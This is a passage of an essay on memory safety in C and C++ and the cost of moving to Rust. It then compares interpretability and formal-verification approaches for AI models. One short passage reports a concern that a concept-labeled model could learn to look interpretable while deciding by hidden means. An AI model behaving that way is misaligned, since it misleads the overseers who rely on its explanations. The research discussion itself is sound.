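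In June the safety group agreed to write a single specification. Sutter expected it to be ready in time for C++29, with a white paper as the fallback. The outline, *Skeleton Document for Profiles* (Bindels, 2026), followed in July. It consists mostly of empty sections, and its chapter on specific profiles has one entry, "Profile 1: TBD". Stroustrup has separately drafted profiles for type safety and for setting variables before use, so the work is further along than the outline suggests. The November meeting dealt mostly with a different dispute, and Sutter's account of the meeting mentions no progress on Profiles.

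The committee is also trying to reduce undefined behavior directly. In June it added a catalog of every known case to the draft of C++29, and it planned to review a proposal for dealing with them line by line.

### What C++26 changes

*C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026) describes two main improvements to memory safety in C++26. One concerns local variables that the programmer forgot to set. Reading such a variable used to be undefined behavior, and the program might pick up a password or an address that earlier code had left in memory. C++26 requires the compiler to give the variable a definite value unless the programmer opts out. Reading it is still a mistake, but it can no longer expose leftover data.

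The other improvement is a hardened standard library, which checks bounds in dozens of common operations on lists, strings and similar types. Sutter says programmers get these benefits just by recompiling, though with current compilers a team usually has to turn on the library checks with a build setting.

C++26 also adds contracts, which let programmers state what a function requires, such as a number above zero. The new library checks build on them, according to think-cell's *Trip Report*. Disputes over contracts nearly blocked the whole standard. Build settings can determine whether a program enforces them, and critics wanted checks that nobody could switch off. C++26 failed its first international approval ballot in the autumn of 2026, after five national standards bodies objected to contracts for the first time.

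Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that in November the committee added a label that makes a particular check always apply, and voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send C++26 out for a second ballot. Dargo (2026) reports in *Trip report* that the committee's current head told a conference how close C++26 had come to cancellation. The second ballot is still to come, but companies can use hardened libraries without waiting for it, as Apple and Google already do.

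### Bounds checks across Google's C++

In ordinary C++, accessing a list item with square brackets does not check whether the index is valid. The hardened library adds the same index check as Java and Rust, and stops the program if the check fails. Programmers don't have to change their code, because the check is inside the library.

Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company introduced these checks. Google turned them on first in its tests, which exposed hundreds of unnoticed bugs, and then in trial environments before production, so that a crash would not take down a service. The average slowdown was only 0.3 percent, but across 100,000 busy servers that would equal the work of about 300. Google acknowledged that the rollout took substantial computing resources.

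Sutter reports that the checks have led Google to fix over 1,000 bugs and should prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by 30 percent across Google's production systems. Only five services opted out entirely, and engineers disabled individual checks in seven places. This is the best evidence for making C and C++ safer instead of leaving them, because the checks cover hundreds of millions of lines of code and took almost no work per line.

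The checks don't prevent use-after-free errors or protect code that uses raw pointers and C arrays. Wallach's password program would be just as vulnerable with them, because it copies text into a plain C buffer. Google found that out-of-bounds errors accounted for 40 percent of the memory-safety exploits that attackers had used over the previous decade, so even perfect bounds checking would not have stopped the other 60 percent.

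Apple's WebKit, the engine behind the Safari browser, has gone further by combining library changes with restrictions on the language, much as Profiles would. Its developers converted over 4 million lines and told the committee that, by their own estimate, their current rules would have prevented most past WebKit exploits. The conversion shows that a determined team can apply profile-like rules to a large C++ program without waiting for the standard.

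### Fil-C

Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, goes much further than a hardened library. It aims to make existing C and C++ programs memory-safe with few or no changes to their source code. The journalist Thomas Claburn lists it with TrapC and Mini-C among several responses to the pressure on C and C++.

Fil-C attaches a hidden record to every pointer that shows which block of memory the pointer may use. The program checks this record before each read or write and stops if the access falls outside the block. When the program frees a block, Fil-C marks it as unusable, so any later access also stops the program. A garbage collector reclaims the memory only once no pointer to it remains, so new data can't be stored there while an old pointer still refers to it.

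This catches both the overflow in the password program and the freed list in the earlier example. It does not catch an overflow from one field of a structure into the next, because the hidden record covers the whole block. The larger drawback is the slowdown, which Pizlo has put at roughly 1.5 to 4 times, depending on the program. Programs also need more memory, and every library they use must be compiled with Fil-C as well. These drawbacks would matter little for an old command-line tool that spends most of its time waiting for files. They would usually rule out Fil-C for a kernel or a busy server, which are the kinds of programs that kept people on C and C++.

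### Memory tagging and Apple's iPhones

Processors can do some of this checking faster. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension works as follows:

1. The processor divides memory into pieces of 16 bytes and stores a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, for each piece.
2. When a program requests memory, the allocator picks a tag, gives it to all the pieces in that block, and puts the same tag in unused bits at the top of the pointer.
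3. On every read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag.
4. If they differ, the processor raises a fault, which normally stops the program.
5. When the program frees the block, the allocator changes the memory's tag, so old pointers no longer match.

The tags take up 4 bits for every 128 bits of memory, or about 3 percent. With 16 possible values, a random tag has a 1 in 16 chance of matching a stray pointer. An attack that needs two independent matches has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. If an attacker can try again after each crash, with new tags every time, the chance of at least one match in 11 tries is about 51 percent (1 − (15/16)^11). A single try on each of 1,000 phones would succeed on about 62 and crash a program on the other 938, giving defenders crash reports to investigate.

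Allocators can do better than purely random tags by giving neighboring blocks different tags, so that an overflow into the next block always causes a fault. But tagging misses errors within a single 16-byte piece of memory. If a record holds an eight-byte password followed by a four-byte number, both fit into one piece, and writing a ninth letter to the password overwrites part of the number without causing a fault. Attackers may also learn the tags instead of guessing them. In 2024 researchers did this on an Arm chip by observing side effects of instructions that the processor ran before knowing whether they were needed.

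Apple tried to close these gaps with Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. Its allocators keep different types of data in separate areas, and tags protect blocks within each area. The processor checks tags immediately, whereas some systems save time by reporting a mismatch later, when an attack may already have succeeded. Apple also added defenses against leaking tags. The protection is always on for the kernel and more than 70 system processes. Apple reported that it tried and failed to rebuild earlier real attacks to get around the protection, which is encouraging, but Apple was testing its own product.

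### CHERI's capabilities

The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International developed CHERI, which protects memory without relying on chance. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which contain an address, the limits of the memory the program may use through it, and permissions such as reading or writing. The processor checks these on every access. A program can narrow a capability's limits but never widen them. A separate hidden bit marks each capability as genuine, and the processor clears it if the program tries to forge or alter one by ordinary means.

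A pointer to the eight-byte password buffer would carry a limit of eight bytes, so copying in a ninth byte would always cause a fault. Freed memory is harder to protect, because an old capability still looks genuine. The system has to find and cancel old capabilities before it reuses the memory, which takes time. Like Fil-C, CHERI normally sets limits around a whole record rather than each field.

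Capabilities are twice the size of ordinary 64-bit pointers, so programs use more memory. Old code also needs changes where it assumes that a pointer is just a number. In a 2021 trial, CHERI's developers adapted about six million lines of C and C++ desktop software by changing about 1,600 lines, or 0.026 percent, which is far less work than a rewrite. The obstacle is that companies need processors that support CHERI, and Arm built its Morello boards as research prototypes.

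Memory tagging has the same limitation to a lesser degree. A software update can add a hardened library to an old phone but can't replace its processor. Routers, cars and industrial controllers stay in use for ten years or more, so new hardware would reach many of them long after a software fix could.

### Whether safer C++ delays the switch

People who favor switching fear that these measures give companies an excuse to keep writing C++. All the shipped measures work mainly at run time, turning a possible takeover into a crash. That is a great improvement for a phone, but in a car a crash can be dangerous. cor3ntin (2024), a C++ committee participant who favors borrow checking, argued that finding errors earlier is cheaper even if it makes code more expensive to write, because a team writes code once but must keep fuzzing it throughout the product's lifetime.

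Their opponents can point to the amount of old code. Google (2025) estimated that it had around a billion lines of C++, which would cost about $1 trillion to rewrite by hand at the rate Wallach cites. Dionne, Rebert and colleagues (2025), in *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale*, note that billions of lines of C++ are in production across the industry. Most of that code will run for years whatever language new projects use, and hardening protects it now.

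Google's record is evidence against the fear that hardening C++ delays the move to safe languages. It hardened its C++ library during the same years in which Android's developers moved most new code to safe languages, and it describes the two as parts of one strategy. But Google has the resources to do both, and a smaller company might well treat a hardened library as a reason to postpone Rust. There seem to be no figures on how often that happens.

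Waiting is riskier with Profiles, because they don't exist yet. In the earlier example of a project that adds 100 memory bugs a year, waiting three years for C++29 would mean 300 new bugs, compared with 30 if the team immediately moved 90 percent of its new code to a safe language. A hardened library would make some of those 300 harder to exploit, but a team can turn that on today. The case for staying with C++ is therefore strong for existing code and much weaker for new components, unless they depend so heavily on old C++ that connecting another language would take more work than it saves.

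## What switching costs, what staying costs, and how far adoption has gone

Adopting a hardened library takes a team almost no work per line of code, while rewriting most old code used to take too much work to be practical. AI has made translating the code easy, but switching involves much more than translation. AI has also increased the burden of staying with C and C++, because it finds bugs faster than people fix them.

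### The price of a line

The table gives each cost per line of the original program. The first row is the industry estimate that Wallach cites, and the last uses the average price per symbol that Arvinte and Cornelius report for Intel's translator.

| Rewrite | Bill | Original lines | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software in general, by hand | $1 trillion | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| Bun, by AI agents | $165,000 | 535,496 | 31 cents |
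| curl, the second Rust version | $8,600 | 185,000 | 5 cents |
| libgit2's command-line example, by IDEAS | $2,530 (4,600 symbols at 55 cents) | 112,000 | 2 cents |

Migrating a billion lines of code would cost between $23 million and $310 million at the AI prices. Bun's port appears to be more than 3,000 times cheaper than porting by hand.

That comparison is too generous to AI, because $1,000 a line seems high. By Donald Reifer's figures, new C code for embedded weapon systems cost about $175 a line in the 1990s, and few kinds of software cost more. Jarred Sumner, who ran the Bun port, thought three engineers could have done the port by hand in about a year. At $300,000 per engineer, that would have cost $900,000, or less than $2 a line. Sumner may have been optimistic, since each engineer would have had to port about 700 lines a working day. But on these figures, AI made the port about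 five times cheaper. The trillion-dollar estimate may also include testing, deployment and lost time, which the AI figures mostly leave out.

### What the small figures leave out

The largest cost left out is people's time. A developer spent eight hours repairing the libgit2 translation, which at $150 an hour raises its cost from 2.3 to 3.3 cents a line. The developer did not test every command in that time.

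If a reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour, reviewing all 1,009,272 lines that Bun's port added would take about 5,000 hours and cost around $757,000, more than four times the bill for the model. The model and the review together would cost slightly more than Sumner's port by hand, although a careful team would review the hand port too. AI rewrites are cheap largely because people don't read most of the code, leaving tests and other AI agents to catch the mistakes.

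Writing those tests is cheap for small libraries. In Intel's trial with 68 such libraries, the median cost was $4.20, but the average was $13.20 because a few took much more work. For a library of 600 lines, the average comes to about 2 cents a line, as much as IDEAS spent on translating libgit2. Arvinte and Cornelius don't expect the method to extend easily to millions of lines, because an agent would first need a reliable way to divide up the program.

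Other costs don't depend on the number of lines. Some hardware has no Rust compiler, and a company that uses it may have to build the support itself. Safety standards for cars and aircraft require a qualified compiler, and the manufacturer also has to show that the rewritten product is safe, even if the old one ran for years without trouble. Nobody seems to have published a price per line for this.

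Training developers adds to the cost of switching. Google surveyed more than 1,000 of its developers who had written Rust at work in 2022. Over two thirds felt confident contributing to Rust code within two months. A third said they became as productive in Rust as in their other languages within two months, and more than half said it took them four months or less. If a developer paid $300,000 a year works at half speed for four months, the lost work costs $50,000. At that rate, training three developers costs nearly as much as all the model usage for Bun.

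Companies recover some of the cost of switching later. Lars Bergstrom, a director of engineering at Google, said in 2024 that teams that rewrote C++ services in Rust needed less than half the effort to build and maintain them. He also said that rewriting Go services in Rust took about as much effort as the Go versions had. A second version is usually easier to write because the team already knows what the program has to do, but the Go teams had that advantage too, so at least part of the gain probably came from leaving C++. These figures come from one company, and Google had already built tools and courses that a smaller firm would have to buy or do without.

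### Who pays for shared code

A company that rewrites its own product gets the benefit itself. If it rewrites an open-source library, every other user benefits for free, including its competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Many of these libraries depend on a few volunteers.

Charities and technology companies cover some of the cost. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) announced a $100,000 grant for 2026 from Craig Newmark Philanthropies to the Internet Security Research Group. This nonprofit funds a memory-safe version of sudo, the command for running programs as an administrator, and Ubuntu has adopted that version. In June, OpenAI promised $600,000 to support Rust and its maintainers, including OpenAI's own membership fee (Rust Foundation, 2026). Canonical also has an interest in Ubuntu's mature C code, and *Investing in automated C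 to Rust translation* (2026), a post on Ubuntu's forum, discusses what to do about that code.

The most ambitious plan was *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It proposed a temporary nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. The project would cost $100 million, or $1 a line, and IFP assumed about 70 percent of that would go to expert staff. The nonprofit would choose the libraries, check the translations, and work with maintainers and Linux distributors to get people to use them. IFP wanted the government to contribute $50 million to $75 million and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon to pay 30 to 40 percent. It also wanted federal purchasing guidelines to favor memory-safe software.

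IFP estimated that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumed that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one causes $4.8 million of damage. Preventing a vulnerability is then worth

$3,000 + 0.005 × $4,800,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the project would have to prevent about 74,000 memory vulnerabilities, or 740 per million lines. That is close to Google's historical figure for the most exposed C and C++ components in Android, and many libraries probably have far fewer. But the project would break even at 37 per million. Curl, a mature and well-tested program, had 14 confirmed memory vulnerabilities in less than a year, as of mid-November 2026, or about 76 per million lines.

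So the case for the project holds even if bugs are much less common. It depends more on the assumptions that the translations add no serious vulnerabilities and that people adopt them. Ubuntu's Rust command-line tools brought 44 new CVEs. IFP acknowledged that existing tests might not be enough to show that the translations behave like the originals, and that maintainers who don't know Rust might not want the new code. Its selection criteria also conflict somewhat, because it wanted libraries with few maintainers and good tests, but libraries with few maintainers often have poor tests.

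No government agency appears to have funded the nonprofit. The White House budget office loosened purchasing rules in January 2026 by withdrawing the common security form. Translation now costs much less than IFP budgeted, as Bun and curl show, but nobody has taken on translating and checking thousands of small libraries and getting them adopted.

### What it costs to stay

The number of published vulnerabilities has roughly doubled in a year. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new ones to people searching for bugs with AI.

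Fixes have not kept up. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software:

| | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 (Openwall (2026)) | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 (Anthropic (2026)) | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

The share that maintainers had fixed doubled to 12 percent, but the number still open tripled. Both counts are rough. Anthropic itself sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms. Outside security firms reviewed another group of findings and confirmed 94 percent. The number of fixes is less certain, since VulnCheck found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 when its detailed ledger showed only 202.

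Only some of these flaws result from using C and C++. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compared 186 vulnerabilities publicly credited to AI with all 40,323 published in 2026 up to that point. Memory corruption made up about 18 percent of the recorded causes in the full set. If that share has held, about 18,000 of this year's 100,000 vulnerabilities are memory bugs. Among those credited to AI, the share was at least half (Verma gives both 50.1 and 57.7 percent). Verma works for Securin, which sells vulnerability management, and the AI group is small, but the difference is large.

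There are two likely reasons for this. Researchers point AI at important infrastructure, much of which is written in C or C++. Memory bugs are also easy to confirm, because an agent can write a test that crashes the program. With an odd permission, the agent may have to guess whether it is a mistake.

AI also finds memory bugs that older methods miss. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google runs on new code in V8, Chrome's C++ JavaScript engine, which is tested unusually thoroughly. From April to September 2026, the AI system Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities that developers then fixed, and a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines found 37. Only about a quarter of the bugs were found by both, although Groß's further experiments put the potential overlap nearer 60 percent. A C++ team that wants to find as many bugs as possible now has to run both kinds of tool and fix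 what each one finds.

So far, exploitation has grown more slowly than defenders' workload. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the number of vulnerabilities known to be under attack grew by 10 percent over the previous six months, while published vulnerabilities grew by 45 percent. According to The Next Web, VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. Verma found that AI-discovered flaws were four times as likely as others to be exploited, but that result is based on four cases, so VulnCheck's larger sample is more convincing.

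VulnCheck warns that exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years, but Google's threat researchers already see a faster rise in exploitation. They recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Most of the growth seems to have come from flaws that were already public. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out what a patch repaired and attack customers who haven't installed it. If so, every published fix to a C program creates a new risk for customers who are slow to install it. Verma mentions a flaw in nginx, a web server written in C, for which 37 different exploits became public in little more than a week.

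Faster discovery makes a program safer if the team can keep up with the repairs. The C++ project described earlier adds 100 memory bugs a year and has 241 undiscovered ones. If AI cuts their half-life from two years to one, the team has to fix about 170 bugs in the first year instead of 100. The number left in the code then falls toward 100, but the yearly repairs also return to 100, because people eventually find whatever bugs the team adds. At IFP's figure of $3,000 per bug, that is $300,000 a year for as long as the team keeps writing C++. If the team also moves 90 percent of its new code to a safe language, it fixes about 125 bugs in the first year and 39 in the third, and the bill eventually falls to $30,000 a year.

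AI bug-finding therefore strengthens the case for writing new code in a memory-safe language. Its effect on old code depends on who maintains that code. A well-funded project can fix the reported bugs and make its C safer, while a volunteer maintaining a library alone may receive more reports than they can read.

### How much software has switched

No single percentage describes how far adoption has gone. A project can write most of its new code in a memory-safe language while nearly all of its existing code is still in C, and a firm can count as a Rust user because of one small tool.

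The best broad figures for existing code come from *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects*, a 2024 study by CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia and Canada. It covered 172 projects from a list of critical open-source software and found memory-unsafe code in 52 percent of them. Memory-unsafe languages accounted for 55 percent of all lines. The share of lines is more informative, because the share of projects counts a project with a little C the same as one written entirely in C. Among the ten largest projects, the median unsafe share was higher, at 62.5 percent. The agencies also checked three projects written in memory-safe languages, and all three depended on components in unsafe ones.

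Rust's share of Linux depends heavily on whether one counts all code or only recent additions. Rust made up only 0.3 percent of the Rust and C code in version 6.19, but about 12 percent of the net lines added between versions 6.16 and 6.19, partly because developers copied in an existing library. In Android, Rust makes up more than half of new native code written in Rust or C++.

Surveys measure adoption by people and firms rather than by amount of code. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 14.8 percent of developers had used Rust in the past year, up from 12.6 percent in 2024. About 23.5 percent had used C++ and 22 percent C. In the Rust Project's 2024 survey, 45 percent of respondents said their organization made non-trivial use of Rust. People who answer a survey about Rust are much more likely to work at an organization that uses it, so the figure doesn't represent firms in general. Rust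 figures also understate the use of memory-safe languages in general, since Python, Java and C# are all more popular than Rust, though most of their users were never going to write C.

### Microsoft's goal and its record

Microsoft has some of the world's largest C and C++ products. In September 2022 Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, wrote that it was time to stop using C and C++ for certain new projects. GeekWire's *Orange crabs in the machine* reports that he recommended Rust where a garbage collector could not be used.

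In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, went much further in a LinkedIn job advertisement. Hunt's goal was to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030", with a target of one million lines of code per engineer per month. An engineer who costs $300,000 a year costs $25,000 a month, so the target implies 2.5 cents a line before paying for the model, about what IDEAS spent. At 200 lines an hour, though, reading a million lines would take 5,000 hours, so the target is possible only if software does nearly all of the checking.

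Many readers took the post as company policy. Four days later, Hunt added a clarification saying that the work was a research project and that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust with AI (reproduced in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*). Microsoft's head of communications, Frank Shaw, also denied any such plan for Windows 11, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies rewriting Windows 11 using AI* (2025).

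Microsoft's actual progress is slower and more practical. In September 2026, Victor Ciura, who works on the company's Rust tools, announced in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that Rust had joined Microsoft's best-supported languages for internal development. A team can now take a Rust project from a developer's machine to release with approved tools that meet Microsoft's security rules. C++, C# and TypeScript have the same status, so the change doesn't require anyone to stop using C++.

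Microsoft needed a dedicated team to connect Rust's compiler to the code generator in its own C++ compiler. Rust's compiler normally relies on LLVM, but Microsoft had spent decades building crash analysis, security features and a way of patching running programs around its own generator. With the two connected, Rust programs get the same features, and future improvements reach both languages. No price per line of code includes the cost of this work, which few companies could afford.

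More than 100 Microsoft code repositories now build with the new system, and more join each week. Other Rust projects at the company may still use the standard compiler, so the number using Rust may be higher. Ciura doesn't say how many repositories Microsoft has in total, but writes that C++ still dominates and that many systems will use both languages for years.

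## What AI would switch to, and what it would cost

A company that gives up C++ can move to Rust, a finished language that is about as fast. AI developers who wanted to give up today's neural networks would have nothing comparable to move to. The candidates are mostly research projects, and the drawbacks of switching have been measured for only some of them.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the predictions are good. A programmer wrote every line of a C program and could in principle explain it, but nobody chose a network's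 individual weights, so nobody can say in advance what a particular one does.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

Almost every weight in an ordinary model is in use, so tracing one behavior means following an enormous number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with far fewer connections. The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had about one in 1,000 left. A model with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

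The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component, an attention head, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the quotation has to close. With the rest of the network frozen, the model still did the task almost perfectly. When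 the researchers disabled only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, another model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers reasoned that a long enough list would weaken the signal so much that the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

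That explains a model's behavior better than researchers usually can, but the behaviors are very small. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day, and they had picked those circuits because they looked simple. Even so, the parts of the bracket circuit had hundreds of further connections to the rest of the network. Commenting on the forum post that announced the work (leogao (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

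Later work has examined individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the ordinary model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The Fil-C compiler makes programs only 1.5 to 4 times slower, and even that is usually too much for kernels and busy servers.

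Some of this penalty may disappear. The current training method leaves many neurons inactive, for example, and Gao and colleagues see room for better software. But AI chips multiply full blocks of numbers efficiently and gain little from zeros scattered among them. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and they have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They want to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use them to learn what to look for in larger models rather than to replace ordinary ones.

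### Steerling, a model with labeled concepts

Guide Labs took a much cheaper approach. In *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), it announced a model with about eight billion weights and called it the first inherently interpretable language model. The model's computation passes through a layer in which thousands of units each represent a labeled concept. The company says users can trace any token the model produces to the prompt, these concepts and the training data. They can also increase or reduce a concept's influence without retraining the model.

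*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling's average score on standard tests is within about 10 percent of the scores of open models of similar size, whose developers used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If the labels do explain what the model does, the penalty for making a model interpretable could be modest, at least at this size.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised this doubt. Training appears to reward the model for activating the labeled concepts in the right places. A model could learn to do that while making its decisions in some other way, and it would look interpretable when it wasn't.

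Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing Steerling's concepts corrects the model's mistakes. They gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognized the ones in danger. It recognized 47 of the 132 dangerous cases that doctors had written and missed the other 85. The researchers then changed the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of danger in several ways, and changed randomly chosen concepts for comparison. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

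| Change to the model | Missed cases corrected | Correct detections lost | Cases caught afterward (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Danger concepts switched off | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Danger concepts set to a high value typical of correct detections | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Every change made the model worse, and changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. It's also odd that switching off the danger concepts made the model detect any danger at all. This is only one task, and the researchers scored it crudely, by searching the answers for words such as those for emergencies. Still, it is a bad result for a model whose main selling point is that people can steer it through its concepts. A Steerling user can't yet rely on a concept's label the way a Rust programmer can rely on the compiler to reject a use after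 free.

### Proving that a system stays within limits

A different group of researchers wants AI systems to come with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a system with three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. Sanjit Seshia, a co-author, also helps lead the Wisconsin group that wants to certify translations from C to Rust for DARPA.

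Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range of values to cover different patients. The specification might require blood sugar to stay above a dangerously low level. The verifier would have to show that the controller's doses meet this requirement for every patient within the range. During use, a monitor could compare the patient's readings with the equations and hand control to a simpler, well-tested program if the two stopped matching.

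The proof is reliable only to the extent that the equations describe the world accurately. If a patient takes a drug missing from the world model, the proof is still valid, but the patient may be in danger. Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the worst threats from AI involve biology and human behavior, which nobody can model in enough detail. I find this convincing for an AI that advises millions of people, but much less so for a pump, a power grid or a chip, which engineers already model well.

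Britain's research agency ARIA put £59 million into the idea through a program called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The British government spent a little more than that on CHERI. ARIA planned to build shared mathematical tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and to try them in areas such as electricity grids. No one has published a price for the largest item, which would be a world model detailed enough for a general-purpose AI.

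### How large a network a verifier can handle

If the controller is a neural network, someone has to prove things about the network, which is hard even for small ones. Many neurons output zero when their result is negative, so a verifier has to consider both cases for each neuron whose result could be positive or negative. Thirty such neurons give about a billion combinations.

Verifiers avoid most of this by calculating ranges. Suppose the input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the first copy minus the second. The output is always 0. A verifier that stores only the range of each neuron loses the information that the copies are equal, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final range may be too wide to prove anything. Better tools track how neurons depend on each other and split the problem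 into cases only where necessary.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks with 300 neurons each, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Tools in the field's annual competition now handle image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually prove only narrow properties, such as that changing each pixel of one picture very slightly can't change its label. The largest language models have trillions of weights, and few people would be reassured by a proof that small changes to one sentence leave the answer the same.

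Understanding a network can make proofs about it easier. Jason Gross and colleagues showed this in 2024 with tiny transformers that find the largest of a few numbers. A proof based on how the model worked was much shorter than one that tried all the inputs. It could also be less precise, because the researchers had to allow for whatever they didn't understand. Weight-sparse models might help here, but the computing they need would still be expensive.

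### Checking the output instead of the model

The Rust compiler checks the code, so nobody has to verify the programmer who wrote it. Similarly, when a machine can check an AI's output, developers can check the output instead of verifying the AI. This kind of checking is the closest equivalent to Rust for AI today.

AI models now write proofs of research-level theorems in Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program checks every step. A mathematician who trusts that checker and has read the theorem doesn't need to know how the model found the proof, or whether the model is reliable in general. The same approach works for software: the AI writes a program along with a proof that it meets a specification, and the checker rejects the pair if any step fails. An existing model can be used this way without changing its design or making it less capable.

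Without AI, such proofs are expensive. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, spent about 11 person-years proving that the code matches its specification. At $300,000 per person-year, that is about $380 a line, more than 1,000 times what Bun's team spent on AI to port a line of Zig. AI should make proofs far cheaper, as it did translation, but I know of no reliable price per line yet.

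The specification has to match what people want. Suppose a team requires only that a sorting program output numbers in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept its proof. The team also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A missing requirement like this is easy to notice for sorting, but harder for a web browser, whose full specification would be enormous. DARPA's translators ran into the same difficulty when the only description of a C program was its code.

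This method also covers only some uses of AI. A checker can't verify that medical advice is sound, that a summary includes the main point or that an agent should have sent an email. An agent's actions need some other protection.

### Reading the networks that exist

Another option is to keep today's models and study them better, much as Google hardened its old C++ code instead of rewriting it. This option became more attractive in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that ordinary networks are far easier to understand than most researchers thought.

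The standard view was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which researchers call superposition. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition is common, researchers learn little from knowing that a neuron is active. Many therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to turn the activations into a longer list of cleaner features.

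In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main examples. When he retrained the early image model with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that roughly 90 percent of these have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

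Many apparent mixtures can be explained by their history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had unrelated functions.

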